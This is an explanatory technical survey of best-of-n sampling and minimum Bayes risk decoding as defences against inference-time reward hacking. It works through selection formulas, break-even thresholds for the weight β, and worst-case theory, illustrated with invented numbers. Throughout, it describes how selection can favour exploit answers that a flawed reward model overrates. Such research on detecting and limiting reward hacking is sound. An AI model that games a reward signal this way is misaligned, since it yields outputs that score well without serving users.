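# Similarity-Regularized Best-of-N Sampling and Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding as Defences Against Reward Hacking

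## Best-of-n sampling, reward hacking and choosing by similarity

Best-of-n sampling (BoN) improves a language model's answers without training it further. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. This works well as long as the scores are roughly right. When the scoring model badly overrates some kind of answer, best-of-n tends to select that kind, and more often as n grows. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, proposed a defence that gives extra credit to answers that resemble the rest of the n and needs no further samples. Choosing by resemblance is much older than language models of this kind. It comes from speech recognition, where it is called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding.

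### The selection rule

The language model that writes the answers is the reference model, and the n answers that it writes for one prompt x form the pool, Y. The scores come from a reward model, usually a language model that engineers have fine-tuned on pairs of answers in which people marked the better one. With R(x, y) for the score of answer y, best-of-n returns

$$y_{\text{BoN}} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} R(x, y).$$

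Jinnai and colleagues point out that best-of-n sampling works without access to the model's weights, and that only the reward model has to be updated when preferences change. It is also competitive with methods that train the model. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a test bed for methods that learn from human comparisons, and had crowdworkers compare answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. The workers preferred a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 44.3% of instructions when it answered once, and on 50.7% when it used best-of-1024 sampling. Of the training methods in the study, only PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, did better, at 55.1%.

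R is a proxy reward, an imperfect score that stands in for what the user wants. Nobody can compute true quality directly, so experimenters treat a gold reward, usually the score from a stronger reward model, as if it were true quality. The gold reward also has errors, and these carry over to results that rely on it.

### Why more samples can make the answer worse

Adding an answer to the pool cannot lower the highest proxy reward in it, so the expected proxy reward of the chosen answer rises with n. Its true quality need not rise, since an answer can rank first because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The more answers compete, the more of the winner's score is likely to come from overrating. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest of many bids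 typically overestimates the item's value. An exploit is an answer whose proxy reward is high because the reward model is wrong about it. Reward hacking occurs when selection favours exploits, so that proxy reward rises while true quality stagnates or falls.

Some invented numbers show how little error it takes. Suppose that the quality of ordinary answers spreads evenly between 0 and 1 and that the reward model scores all of them correctly. One answer in a hundred is an exploit, which is worth 0 but scores above 1. A pool of n contains no exploit with probability 0.99^n, and in that case the best answer has an average quality of n/(n + 1). The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore

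$$0.99^{\,n} \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

This is about 0.50 for a single answer, peaks at 0.82 for a pool of 9 or 10, and then falls to 0.80 at n = 16 and 0.27 at n = 128. Enlarging the pool soon brings little further benefit, since the best of 16 ordinary answers already averages 0.94, but the chance of drawing at least one exploit keeps rising, from 15% at n = 16 to 72% at n = 128. Proxy reward rises throughout, so anyone who watched only proxy reward would miss the decline.

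Khalaf and colleagues define this pattern formally. Their definition applies to a selection method with a strength parameter θ, which for best-of-n is n. Raising θ must raise both the expected proxy reward and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which measures how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the reference model's own. Inference-time reward hacking, which happens when the model answers rather than when it trains, occurs if some value θ† gives a higher expected true reward than every larger θ. The largest such value is the hacking threshold, which is 10 in the invented example.

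They also prove that for a family of methods that includes best-of-n, expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It helps to think in ranks instead of raw scores. Let u be the fraction of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random answer. The winner among n answers then has density nu^(n−1), which piles up near 1 as n grows. If g(u) is the average true quality of answers at rank u, best-of-n delivers

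$$\int_0^1 n\,u^{\,n-1}\, g(u)\, du,$$

and for very large n this approaches the quality of the answers at the extreme top of the ranking. Reward hacking is thus a matter of what the reward model puts in its last percentile or so, and a respectable average accuracy says little about that.

As n increases, the average quality of best-of-n's output can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", slightly overstates the result, because best-of-n never gets worse with increasing n if average quality keeps rising with rank all the way to the top.

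*AlpacaFarm* includes an early and much-cited test of whether real reward models give their highest scores to bad responses. Dubois and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and other OpenAI models to simulate human annotators, then trained reward models on the resulting comparisons with 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels flipped at random. Best-of-n kept improving as n grew when no labels were flipped, but with 25% flipped, it improved up to about n = 16 and then got worse.

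Jinnai and colleagues cite this result to motivate their method and describe 25% as the level of disagreement seen in real annotation projects. But Dubois and colleagues chose 25% because it was the smallest noise level they tried that produced the decline. Their noisy simulator was also somewhat more erratic than people, since a fresh annotation disagreed with the majority vote 43% of the time, compared with 35% for human annotators. Reward models trained on real human comparisons are better evidence, and they showed the same rise and fall. The size of the fall is hard to judge because the tables give about 51% against Davinci003 for both best-of-16 and best-of-1024 under human feedback. Jinnai and colleagues also saw a decline beyond n = 32 when they trained the proxy reward model on little data.

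The obvious response is to keep n small. Khalaf and colleagues refine this by tuning the strength of selection to stop near the hacking threshold. In the invented example, stopping early caps expected quality at 0.82, whereas a rule that could filter out exploits would reach about 0.99 with a pool of 128. The pool already contains good answers, but best-of-n lacks a second source of information about which high scores to distrust.

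### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A speech recognizer assigns probabilities to many possible transcripts of a recording. The standard rule, maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, outputs the most probable one. But people who use transcripts mostly care about how many words are wrong, and Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997), in *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*, showed that MAP decoding is not the best rule by that measure. Their alternative picks, from a list of candidates, the transcript with the lowest expected number of word errors. Goel and Byrne (2000), in *Minimum Bayes-risk automatic speech recognition*, developed the approach under its current name, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. "Bayes risk" means expected loss in statistics. In speech recognition the loss is usually the edit distance, the number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to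 turn one transcript into the other.

MAP and MBR decoding can disagree even with three candidates. Say transcript A has probability 0.4, while B and C have 0.3 each. B and C differ from each other by one word and from A by four. MAP decoding outputs A because it is the most probable. But A has an expected 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 word errors, while B has only 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.9 because it is close to C, so MBR decoding ranks B above A. If the loss is 1 for any mismatch and 0 for an exact match, the similarity between B and C no longer matters and MBR decoding reduces to MAP decoding, as Goel, Kumar and Byrne (2004) note in *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition*.

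Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, applied the rule to translation. For years afterwards, most implementations drew their candidates from beam search, which looks for high-probability outputs. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued against searching for such outputs with neural translation models. These models spread their probability over a huge number of translations. When Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 English translations for each Nepali test sentence, all 1,000 were different for 86.8% of the sentences. The most probable output is therefore close to arbitrary, and earlier work had found that it is often the empty string. Eikema and Aziz proposed applying MBR decoding to random samples from the model, and later work on language models adopted this approach.

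For a pool Y of n answers and a function U that measures the similarity of two texts, the rule is

$$y_{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{y' \in Y} U(y, y').$$

The chosen answer is the y with the highest mean similarity to the pool. The mean includes y's similarity to itself, but with most similarity measures this adds the same amount for every answer and doesn't change the choice. For U, work on translation uses automatic translation metrics, while Jinnai and colleagues use the cosine similarity of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

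MBR decoding picks the medoid of the pool, the member with the highest average similarity to all the members, including itself. A medoid is like a mean, but it must be one of the points. In a pool of five answers, four ordinary ones might have similarity 0.8 to one another, and an outlier might have similarity 0.2 to each of them. Each ordinary answer then has a mean similarity of (1 + 3 × 0.8 + 0.2)/5 = 0.72, and the outlier has (1 + 4 × 0.2)/5 = 0.36. The calculation uses no reward model.

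### Typicality as a defence

Eikema and Aziz already saw choosing by similarity as protection against freak outputs, writing that "occasional pathologies in the set pose no threat". Their models produced an empty translation at least once in 1,000 samples for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the language pair, but only about once in each of those cases. If all the other samples are unique too, the empty string appears as often as a good translation, but its mean similarity is lower because it resembles nothing else in the pool.

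Their results were mixed at that scale. With pools of 30, MBR decoding beat beam search on the language pairs with little training data (26.0 against 24.3 on the translation metric METEOR, averaged over the test sets) but scored lower between German and English (34.4 against 37.1). A follow-up, *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Eikema and Aziz, 2021), enlarged the pool from 30 to 405 and found that translations kept improving. Beam search, by contrast, produces worse translations when it searches harder for probable outputs. Best-of-n has a similar weakness, because optimizing a flawed score harder exploits its flaws, whereas a larger pool only gives MBR decoding a better estimate of what is typical. The pool of 405 required 405² = 164,025 similarity computations per sentence.

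Choosing by similarity may also help against reward hacking. If exploits are rare in the pool and unlike the ordinary answers, they have low mean similarity, so a rule that gives weight to mean similarity should avoid them without anyone having to know what they look like.

Both conditions can fail. An exploit need not look as strange as an empty translation does. In *AlpacaFarm*, best-of-16 roughly doubled the average length of answers, from 278 to 570 characters, and such padding could leave an answer about as close to its neighbours as before. The method also suits translation particularly well, because good translations of one sentence are mostly alike. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives an example from customer service, where the prompt asks for either troubleshooting steps or a warranty email, but not both. MBR decoding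 chose an answer that mixed the two, since a mixture is fairly similar to everything. On the paper's pools built to contain several kinds of answer, the chosen answer was the most central of its own kind in only 36% or 48% of cases, depending on the similarity measure.

A simpler objection to MBR decoding on its own is that it discards the reward model, which can be wrong about a few answers and still be informative about the others. Jinnai and Morimura, with Kaito Ariu and Kenshi Abe, all of the Japanese company CyberAgent, therefore kept both signals, adding mean similarity, times a weight β, to the proxy reward. They called the rule RBoN-WD when they released the paper in April 2024, and renamed it MBR-BoN in the version published under the same title at NAACL, a leading computational linguistics conference (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2025).

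## When adding similarity to the reward blocks an exploit

MBR-BoN starts from the same pool as best-of-n and changes only the quantity that decides the winner. It returns

$$y_{\text{MBR-BoN}} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \left[ R(x, y) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{y' \in Y} U(y, y') \right].$$

Setting β to 0 removes the similarity term and leaves plain best-of-n. As β goes to infinity, the rule turns into MBR decoding, with proxy reward used only to break ties. For values in between, an answer whose mean similarity is higher by 0.1 can make up a deficit of 0.1β in proxy reward.

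*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024), an early draft of the MBR-BoN paper, instead subtracts β times an answer's average distance from the pool. It defines distance as 1 minus similarity, so this lowers every answer's total by β and does not change which answer is chosen.

β is in the units of the reward. If someone multiplies all of a reward model's scores by ten, β must also grow tenfold to produce the same choices. Reward models differ widely in scale, which is probably part of the reason why the values that Jinnai and colleagues tuned run from 0.05 to 20.

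### The procedure

For one prompt, the method of Jinnai and colleagues takes five steps.

1. Sample n answers from the reference model. They used pools of up to 128 answers and capped each answer at 256 tokens (word pieces). They also used nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of candidates that together have 90% of the probability.
2. Run the reward model on each answer to get its proxy reward.
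3. Run an embedding model on each answer to get a vector. They used all-mpnet-base-v2, a public model for comparing sentences.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each answer's vector and every vector in the pool, including its own, and average the results. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.
5. Multiply each average by β, add the proxy reward, and return the answer with the highest total.

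Only the last step involves β, so comparing twenty values of β means generating, scoring and embedding the answers once and repeating a trivial calculation twenty times.

The embedding model receives the answers without the prompt and makes no judgement about their quality. It only determines which answers count as unusual.

### Mean similarity as a dot product

Comparing every answer with every other takes n² comparisons, and Jinnai and colleagues list this quadratic cost among the limitations of their method. For cosine similarity, however, a shortcut gives exactly the same numbers. Divide each embedding by its length to get a unit vector, e_i for answer i. The cosine similarity of answers i and j is then the dot product of e_i and e_j, and the mean similarity of answer i is

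$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_i \cdot e_j \;=\; e_i \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j\right) \;=\; e_i \cdot \bar{e}.$$

The vector ē is the average of the pool's unit embeddings. A program can compute it once and then take one dot product per answer, so the computation grows linearly with the pool size n. A pool of 128 needs 128 dot products instead of 16,384.

DeNero, Chiang and Knight (2009), in *Fast Consensus Decoding over Translation Forests*, proved the general form of this identity. If a similarity measure is a weighted sum of features of the second sentence, an answer's average similarity to a list equals its similarity to the list's average features. BLEU, a standard translation metric based on overlapping phrases, doesn't have this form, but DeNero and colleagues put average features into it as an approximation. This improved translations about as much as MBR decoding did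 and ran 80 times faster on lists of 1,000 candidates.

The same trick is also only approximate for the neural metric COMET, which passes the embeddings through a further network. In *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2024) averaged the embeddings of 1,024 sampled translations and cut the time for computing similarities from 23.1 to 1.1 seconds per segment. Quality fell slightly, from 74.93 to 74.67 on a separate metric. Jinnai and colleagues cite this and similar work as a reason to expect that MBR-BoN will need less computation in future. With their own similarity measure, it can already run in linear time without any loss of accuracy.

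Geometrically, the dot product of e_i and ē is the length of ē times the cosine of the angle between them, so MBR decoding picks the answer whose embedding points most nearly towards the centre of the pool. The squared length of ē equals the average similarity over all pairs in the pool, so ē has length 0.9 if that average is 0.81 and length 0.5 if it is 0.25. Anyone who implements the shortcut has to leave ē at this length. Rescaling it to length 1, as many embedding libraries do by default with single texts, wouldn't change which answer MBR decoding picks, but in MBR-BoN it would in effect divide β by the length of ē, which varies from prompt to prompt.

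In practice, the quadratic number of similarity computations added little time, even without the shortcut. Jinnai and colleagues report that with n = 128 on an NVIDIA T4 GPU, generating the answers took 134 seconds, scoring them took 0.1 seconds and computing the similarities took 2 seconds. MBR-BoN therefore took about 1.5% longer than best-of-n. Their generation library was not built for speed, and with one that was ten times faster, the similarity step would add about 15%.

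The shortcut wouldn't remove all of the 2 seconds either. A graphics processor can do 16,384 dot products almost instantly, so most of the time presumably went on computing the embeddings and on overheads such as saving results to cloud storage. In *Centroid-Based Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues (2024) found that encoding 1,024 candidate translations of a sentence took 247 milliseconds and scoring them pairwise took 322. Averaging can shrink only the scoring time. The encoding time and the much longer generation time still grow at least in proportion to n.

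### A pool of five answers

Whether the similarity term blocks an exploit depends on how many exploits the pool contains. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this. Neither the model nor its thresholds come from Jinnai and colleagues, who chose β by experiment.

Suppose a pool has five answers, some ordinary and some exploits. Similarity is 0.8 between two answers of the same kind and 0.3 between an ordinary answer and an exploit. The highest proxy reward is 1.0 among the ordinary answers and 1.6 among the exploits, so best-of-n returns the exploit with 1.6.

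In a pool of four ordinary answers and one exploit, each ordinary answer has a mean similarity of (1 + 3 × 0.8 + 0.3)/5 = 0.74, where the 1 is its similarity to itself. The exploit's mean similarity is (1 + 4 × 0.3)/5 = 0.44. The similarity term therefore favours an ordinary answer by 0.30β. The exploit's reward is 0.6 higher, so MBR-BoN blocks it if β is above 2.

| Exploits among the five answers | Mean similarity of an ordinary answer | Mean similarity of an exploit | β that blocks the exploit |
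|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.44 | above 2 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.54 | above 6 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.64 | none |

With two exploits, each exploit has a close neighbour and each ordinary answer has one fewer close neighbour, so the gap in mean similarity shrinks to 0.10 and the β needed to block the exploits triples. With three, the exploits are the typical answers, and MBR-BoN favours the exploit at every β. Raising β, which works against two exploits, now increases the exploit's lead from 0.6 at β = 0 to 1.2 at β = 6.

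### The break-even share

The same reasoning works for a pool of any size. Let p be the share of exploits in the pool, a the similarity within a group and b the similarity across groups, with a greater than b. An ordinary answer's mean similarity is

$$(1-p)\,a + p\,b + \frac{1-a}{n},$$

and an exploit's is

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b + \frac{1-a}{n}.$$

The last term in each corrects for the answer's similarity to itself, and it cancels when one subtracts the exploit's mean similarity from the ordinary answer's. This leaves a similarity gap of (1 − 2p)(a − b). If the exploit's proxy reward exceeds that of the best ordinary answer by Δ, MBR-BoN blocks the exploit when p is below one half and

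$$\beta > \frac{\Delta}{(1-2p)(a-b)}.$$

With Δ = 0.6 and a − b = 0.5, as in the pool of five, β must exceed 1.5 when exploits make up 10% of the pool, 3 at 30%, 6 at 40% and 12 at 45%. Above half, no β blocks the exploit. Even a single exploit in a very large pool requires β to exceed Δ/(a − b), which is 1.2 here.

The other factor, a − b, measures how strange the exploits look. Suppose an exploit is an ordinary answer with some flattering padding, so that b is 0.75 rather than 0.3. If one of five answers is such an exploit, blocking it requires β to exceed 0.6/(0.6 × 0.05) = 20, ten times as much as before. A β that large would also override most of the reward model's legitimate judgements.

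The formula doesn't guarantee that exploits are rare. If a reference model makes the same mistake in most of its answers to a question and the reward model doesn't penalize it, the mistaken answers are the typical ones, so the similarity term raises their scores relative to correct answers.

The share p refers to the actual pool, which can differ from the reference model's average by chance. Suppose each answer has a 20% chance of being an exploit and β is 3. In a pool of five, this β can block one exploit but not two, and at least two turn up in 26% of pools. In a pool of 100, it works unless there are 30 or more exploits, which happens in about 1% of pools, provided that the best exploit still scores 1.6. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for MBR decoding alone. Under certain assumptions, MBR decoding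 approaches the best possible choice with high probability at a rate of 1/√n, the same rate at which the random variation in p shrinks.

So far, exploits have been as varied as ordinary answers. They may well be more uniform, for instance if the reward model overrates one stock phrase or a canned refusal. Let c be the similarity between two exploits. For a large pool, the similarity gap becomes (1 − p)(a − b) − p(c − b), which falls to zero at the share

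$$p^{*} = \frac{a-b}{(a-b)+(c-b)}.$$

Exploits need half the pool to become the most typical answers if c equals a. With the similarities from the pool of five, this share drops to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7), or 42%, if the exploits are identical (c = 1). It drops further on open-ended prompts, where ordinary answers vary a lot. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, for example, identical exploits need only 22% of the pool. In the pool of five, making the two exploits identical raises the necessary β from 6 to 10. Exploits that have little in common are easier to block. If c is as low as b, ordinary answers score higher on the similarity term whenever exploits make up less than 100% of the pool.

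The defence relies on ordinary answers outnumbering exploits, so not every efficient version of MBR decoding would provide it. Deguchi and colleagues sort the candidates into clusters and average an answer's similarity over the cluster centres, giving each centre equal weight however many candidates it represents. When they pooled translations from several systems, this slightly improved quality, from 86.7 to 87.0 on COMET, and they attribute the gain to clusters of very different kinds. But equal weighting would help exploits. If the ordinary answers form one cluster and the exploits another, each cluster counts for half, even if the pool contains only one exploit, and the ordinary answers lose the advantage of being more numerous.

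The two-group model also treats all ordinary answers as equally typical. In a real pool, the ordinary answer that beats the exploit may not be the best one. Suppose the exploit has a proxy reward of 1.6 and a mean similarity of 0.44, the best ordinary answer has 1.0 and 0.50, and a more conventional answer has 0.8 and 0.74. At β = 3 the totals are 2.92, 2.50 and 3.02, so MBR-BoN blocks the exploit but returns the conventional answer, because the best answer is also unusual.

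### Why a fixed β fails in very large pools

A larger pool makes mean similarity more reliable, but it also gives the reward model more chances to make an extreme error. If those errors have no upper limit, a fixed β can't keep offsetting them as the pool grows. This argument, like the break-even rule, follows from the formula, not from experiments.

Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so two answers' mean similarities can differ by at most 2, and the similarity term can offset a reward gap of at most 2β. If y* is the answer that MBR-BoN returns and y° is the one that best-of-n would return, then

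$$R(x, y^{\circ}) - R(x, y^{*}) \le 2\beta.$$

The returned answer's proxy reward is therefore at most 2β below the highest in the pool. In the two-group model the limit is tighter, at (a − b)β, which is 0.5β with the similarities used above. A larger pool doesn't raise either limit.

If exploits can't score above some maximum, a large enough β can block them at any n, as long as their share stays below the break-even point. Normally distributed errors have no maximum. By the standard formula (Ma and Tian, 2025), the largest of n standard normal values tends to fall at √(2 ln n) minus a correction that shrinks towards zero, so it grows without limit as n increases, though very slowly. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an approximate average for this largest value of 1.8 standard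 deviations for n = 16, 2.5 for n = 100, 3.9 for n = 10,000 and 4.9 for a million.

Suppose a fifth of the reference model's answers are worthless and similar to one another, and the reward model's scores for them are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The reward model scores the other answers correctly, and the best of them scores 1.0. With the earlier similarities, the gap in mean similarity is 0.3, so β = 2 blocks any worthless answer that scores below 1.6. A pool of 500 contains about 100 worthless answers. Their highest score averages 1.25 and exceeds 1.6 in only about 7% of pools. A pool of 50,000 contains about 10,000 worthless answers. Their highest score averages 1.93 and almost always exceeds 1.6. β would have to be above 3.1 to offset even that average.

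Few people would sample 50,000 answers to one prompt, and with normally distributed errors the problem is mild at ordinary pool sizes. Jinnai and colleagues tuned β at n = 128 and used the same value for smaller pools, so their experiments don't test values of n far above 128. If extreme reward-model errors are more common than under a normal distribution, the problem appears at smaller pool sizes. For an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average largest of n draws rises from 5.2 at n = 100 to 9.8 at n = 10,000.

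Unlimited errors don't always cause reward hacking. Suppose that every answer's quality is normally distributed with standard deviation τ, and that the reward model adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. If m(n) is the average largest of n standard normal values, the quality of best-of-n's choice exceeds the reference model's average by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\; m(n),$$

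which keeps rising with n. An essay on the website gwern.net, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, notes that when two normal quantities are imperfectly correlated, the chance that the same draw is highest on both falls towards 1/n. Best-of-n therefore almost never finds the very best answer in a large pool, but what it finds still improves on average. The fixed β fails in the earlier case because the large errors all belong to the worthless answers, and the ordinary answers have no errors of their own to keep pace.

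One remedy is to raise β as the pool grows. On average, the largest of n normal errors is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so β wouldn't have to grow faster than √(2 ln n) to keep up with the average largest error. But the right multiple of √(2 ln n) depends on the spread of the errors among exploits, which the user doesn't know.

Another option is to replace the proxy reward with the answer's rank, measured as the fraction of the pool that scores below it. An exploit then gains nothing from outscoring other answers by a huge margin. Even if every exploit outranks every ordinary answer, the best exploit leads the best ordinary answer by only p. In the example with a fifth of the answers worthless, any β above 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, blocks the exploits at every pool size. However, ranks also hide how much better one answer is than another. In a pool of 128, the best answer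 would lead the runner-up by 1/128 whether it was slightly better or far better, and a small difference in mean similarity could reverse their order.

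## Theory: distance to the pool and protection against the worst case

The thresholds for β in the previous section come from a pool with only two kinds of answer. Two papers offer more general reasons for adding similarity to the reward. Jinnai and colleagues prove that mean similarity measures an answer's distance from the pool, and infer that MBR-BoN keeps its output close to the reference model. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, interpret such added terms as protection against errors in the proxy reward. The distance result is correct, but it applies to single texts, not to the distribution of a method's outputs. The protection result covers randomized relatives of MBR-BoN, under conditions that exploits can violate.

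### Distance from the pool

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, measures how much work it takes to turn one probability distribution into another, as if each were a set of piles of earth. Moving one unit of probability from text y_i to text y_j costs C(y_i, y_j). A transport plan μ specifies the amount μ_ij that moves between each pair, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

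$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\mu} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mu_{ij}\, C(y_i, y_j).$$

The amounts can't be negative, those leaving y_i must add up to P(y_i), and those arriving at y_j must add up to Q(y_j).

Jinnai and colleagues apply this to a distribution that always returns one answer y and to the pool's empirical distribution, which gives each of the n answers probability 1/n. Their Proposition 1 states that MBR decoding picks the y for which the distance between the two is smallest. The proof is short. All the probability starts at y, and exactly 1/n of it must arrive at each answer in the pool. Only one plan does that, so there is nothing to minimize. With C = 1 − U, its cost is

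$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y' \in Y} C(y,y') \;=\; 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y' \in Y} U(y,y'),$$

and the answer with the smallest distance is the one with the highest mean similarity. (Jinnai and colleagues set C = −U, which gives the same choice.) In the earlier pool of four ordinary answers and one exploit, an ordinary answer is at distance 0.26 and the exploit at 0.56.

The proposition only restates average dissimilarity as a Wasserstein distance. It gives no evidence that central answers are better, and it doesn't use the search for the transport plan with the smallest average distance, which is what distinguishes the Wasserstein distance from a simple average. That search matters when a rule can choose randomly among several answers. Suppose that half of a large pool gives troubleshooting steps and half is warranty emails, with a distance of 0.2 between answers of the same kind and 0.7 between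 kinds. Any single answer is then 0.45 from the pool. A coin flip between one answer of each kind is only 0.2 away, because each answer is matched with the half of the pool that is of its own kind, and a random draw from the pool is at distance 0. MBR decoding finds the closest single answer, but a randomized rule can get much closer.

KL divergence, the usual measure of distance from a reference model, would not work here because it ignores how similar answers are. If the n answers are all different, the KL divergence from "always return y" to the pool's empirical distribution is log n for every y, whether y is typical or highly unusual. Jinnai and colleagues give the example of "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it.", which are unrelated outcomes under KL divergence but near neighbours under the Wasserstein distance. A KL penalty on single answers therefore needs the reference model's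 own probabilities, and with those it becomes the log-probability penalty.

### A central text is not a similar distribution

Closeness to the reference model can also refer to the distribution of a selection rule's outputs over many runs on the same prompt, with a fresh pool each time. The rule is close in this sense if that distribution diverges little from the reference model's. Methods that fine-tune a model usually penalize this divergence, because a small value suggests that the model has kept most of its abilities, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a version of best-of-n that also limits how far the output distribution strays from the reference model's, on the grounds that answers the model rarely gives are more prone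 to reward hacking.

Every rule that returns one of n samples stays fairly close in this sense, however it chooses. It can return y only if y is in the pool, and the chance of that is at most n times the reference model's probability of y. No answer can become more than n times as likely, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] \le \log n,$$

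where π is the rule's output distribution and π_ref the reference model's. For n = 128 the limit is 4.85 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

Best-of-n comes within one nat of this limit. The divergence of its winner's rank density, nu^(n−1), from a uniform one is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 3.86 nats for n = 128. Many papers had used this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, which becomes nearly exact when the pool is unlikely to contain the same answer twice. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. For long answers the difference is negligible. Their bound on the error implies that if no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by at most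 0.03 nats at n = 128.

This calculation also applies to MBR decoding when n is large. As n grows, an answer's mean similarity to the pool approaches its expected similarity to a fresh sample from the reference model, which doesn't depend on the pool. Picking the answer with the highest expected similarity is then best-of-n with that similarity as the score, so its divergence is again about log n − (n − 1)/n. The same is true when the score is the proxy reward plus β times expected similarity. For large n, β therefore changes which answers MBR-BoN selects but has little effect on how far the outputs diverge from the reference model.

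This is an approximation, because the centre varies from pool to pool and the choice shifts with it. If answers varied along a single dimension and followed a normal distribution, these shifts would spread out MBR decoding's outputs enough to reduce the divergence from the reference model at n = 128 to about 1.9 nats. The shifts matter much less when texts differ in many ways at once. Even in the one-dimensional case, MBR decoding is further from the reference model than a random draw from the pool, whose divergence is 0.

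Jinnai and colleagues write that a larger β brings the output closer to the behaviour of the reference model. This is true of the chosen text, which moves towards the centre of what the model tends to write. It doesn't follow that the output distribution also moves closer to the model's, because a model that gives many different answers has a very different distribution from a rule that always gives the most typical one.

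The two kinds of closeness also explain some startling numbers. For 128 answers to a question about actors who started on Broadway, Jinnai and colleagues report KL divergences between 627 and 5,870, with a mean of 1,854. These are hundreds of times the limit of 4.85. But they describe rules that would always return one particular text, for which the divergence is −log π_ref(y), and any particular long text is extremely improbable. Plain sampling, with a divergence of 0, returns equally improbable texts. (The largest value also looks too high. Over 256 tokens it would mean an average probability of about one in nine billion per token, which is implausible under nucleus sampling.)

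Jinnai and colleagues use these numbers to argue that KL divergence is hard to estimate from a small sample. That is a reason not to use it as a penalty on single answers. The KL divergence of best-of-n doesn't have to be estimated from samples, because n determines it almost exactly.

### Regularization as insurance against reward errors

Protection against reward errors might justify the similarity term even if closeness to the reference model doesn't. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein et al., 2022) showed that maximizing a reward minus a penalty can be equivalent to playing a game against an imagined adversary. The adversary sees how the agent behaves, then changes the rewards to hurt it as much as possible within limits that depend on the penalty. An agent that does well in this game does well under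 every reward function within those limits.

Ichihara and colleagues carry this over to the choice of an answer from a pool. The mathematics requires rules that can randomize, so they define two stochastic variants of regularized best-of-n. Each chooses a probability distribution π over the pool and then draws an answer from it. SRBoN-KL uses

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

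and SRBoN-WD uses

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,W(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi).$$

The solution for SRBoN-KL gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(R(x, y)/β). This is nearly best-of-n when β is tiny and nearly sampling from π_ref when β is huge.

Let ε(y) be the amount by which the proxy reward overrates answer y, so that R − ε is the true reward. Theorem 3.1, which restates a result of Brekelmans and colleagues, says that SRBoN-KL solves

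$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R - \varepsilon] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{\varepsilon/\beta}\right] \le 1.$$

It maximizes true reward under the worst error pattern that satisfies the condition. For a given π, that pattern is ε(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which overrates exactly the answers that π returns more often than the reference model does.

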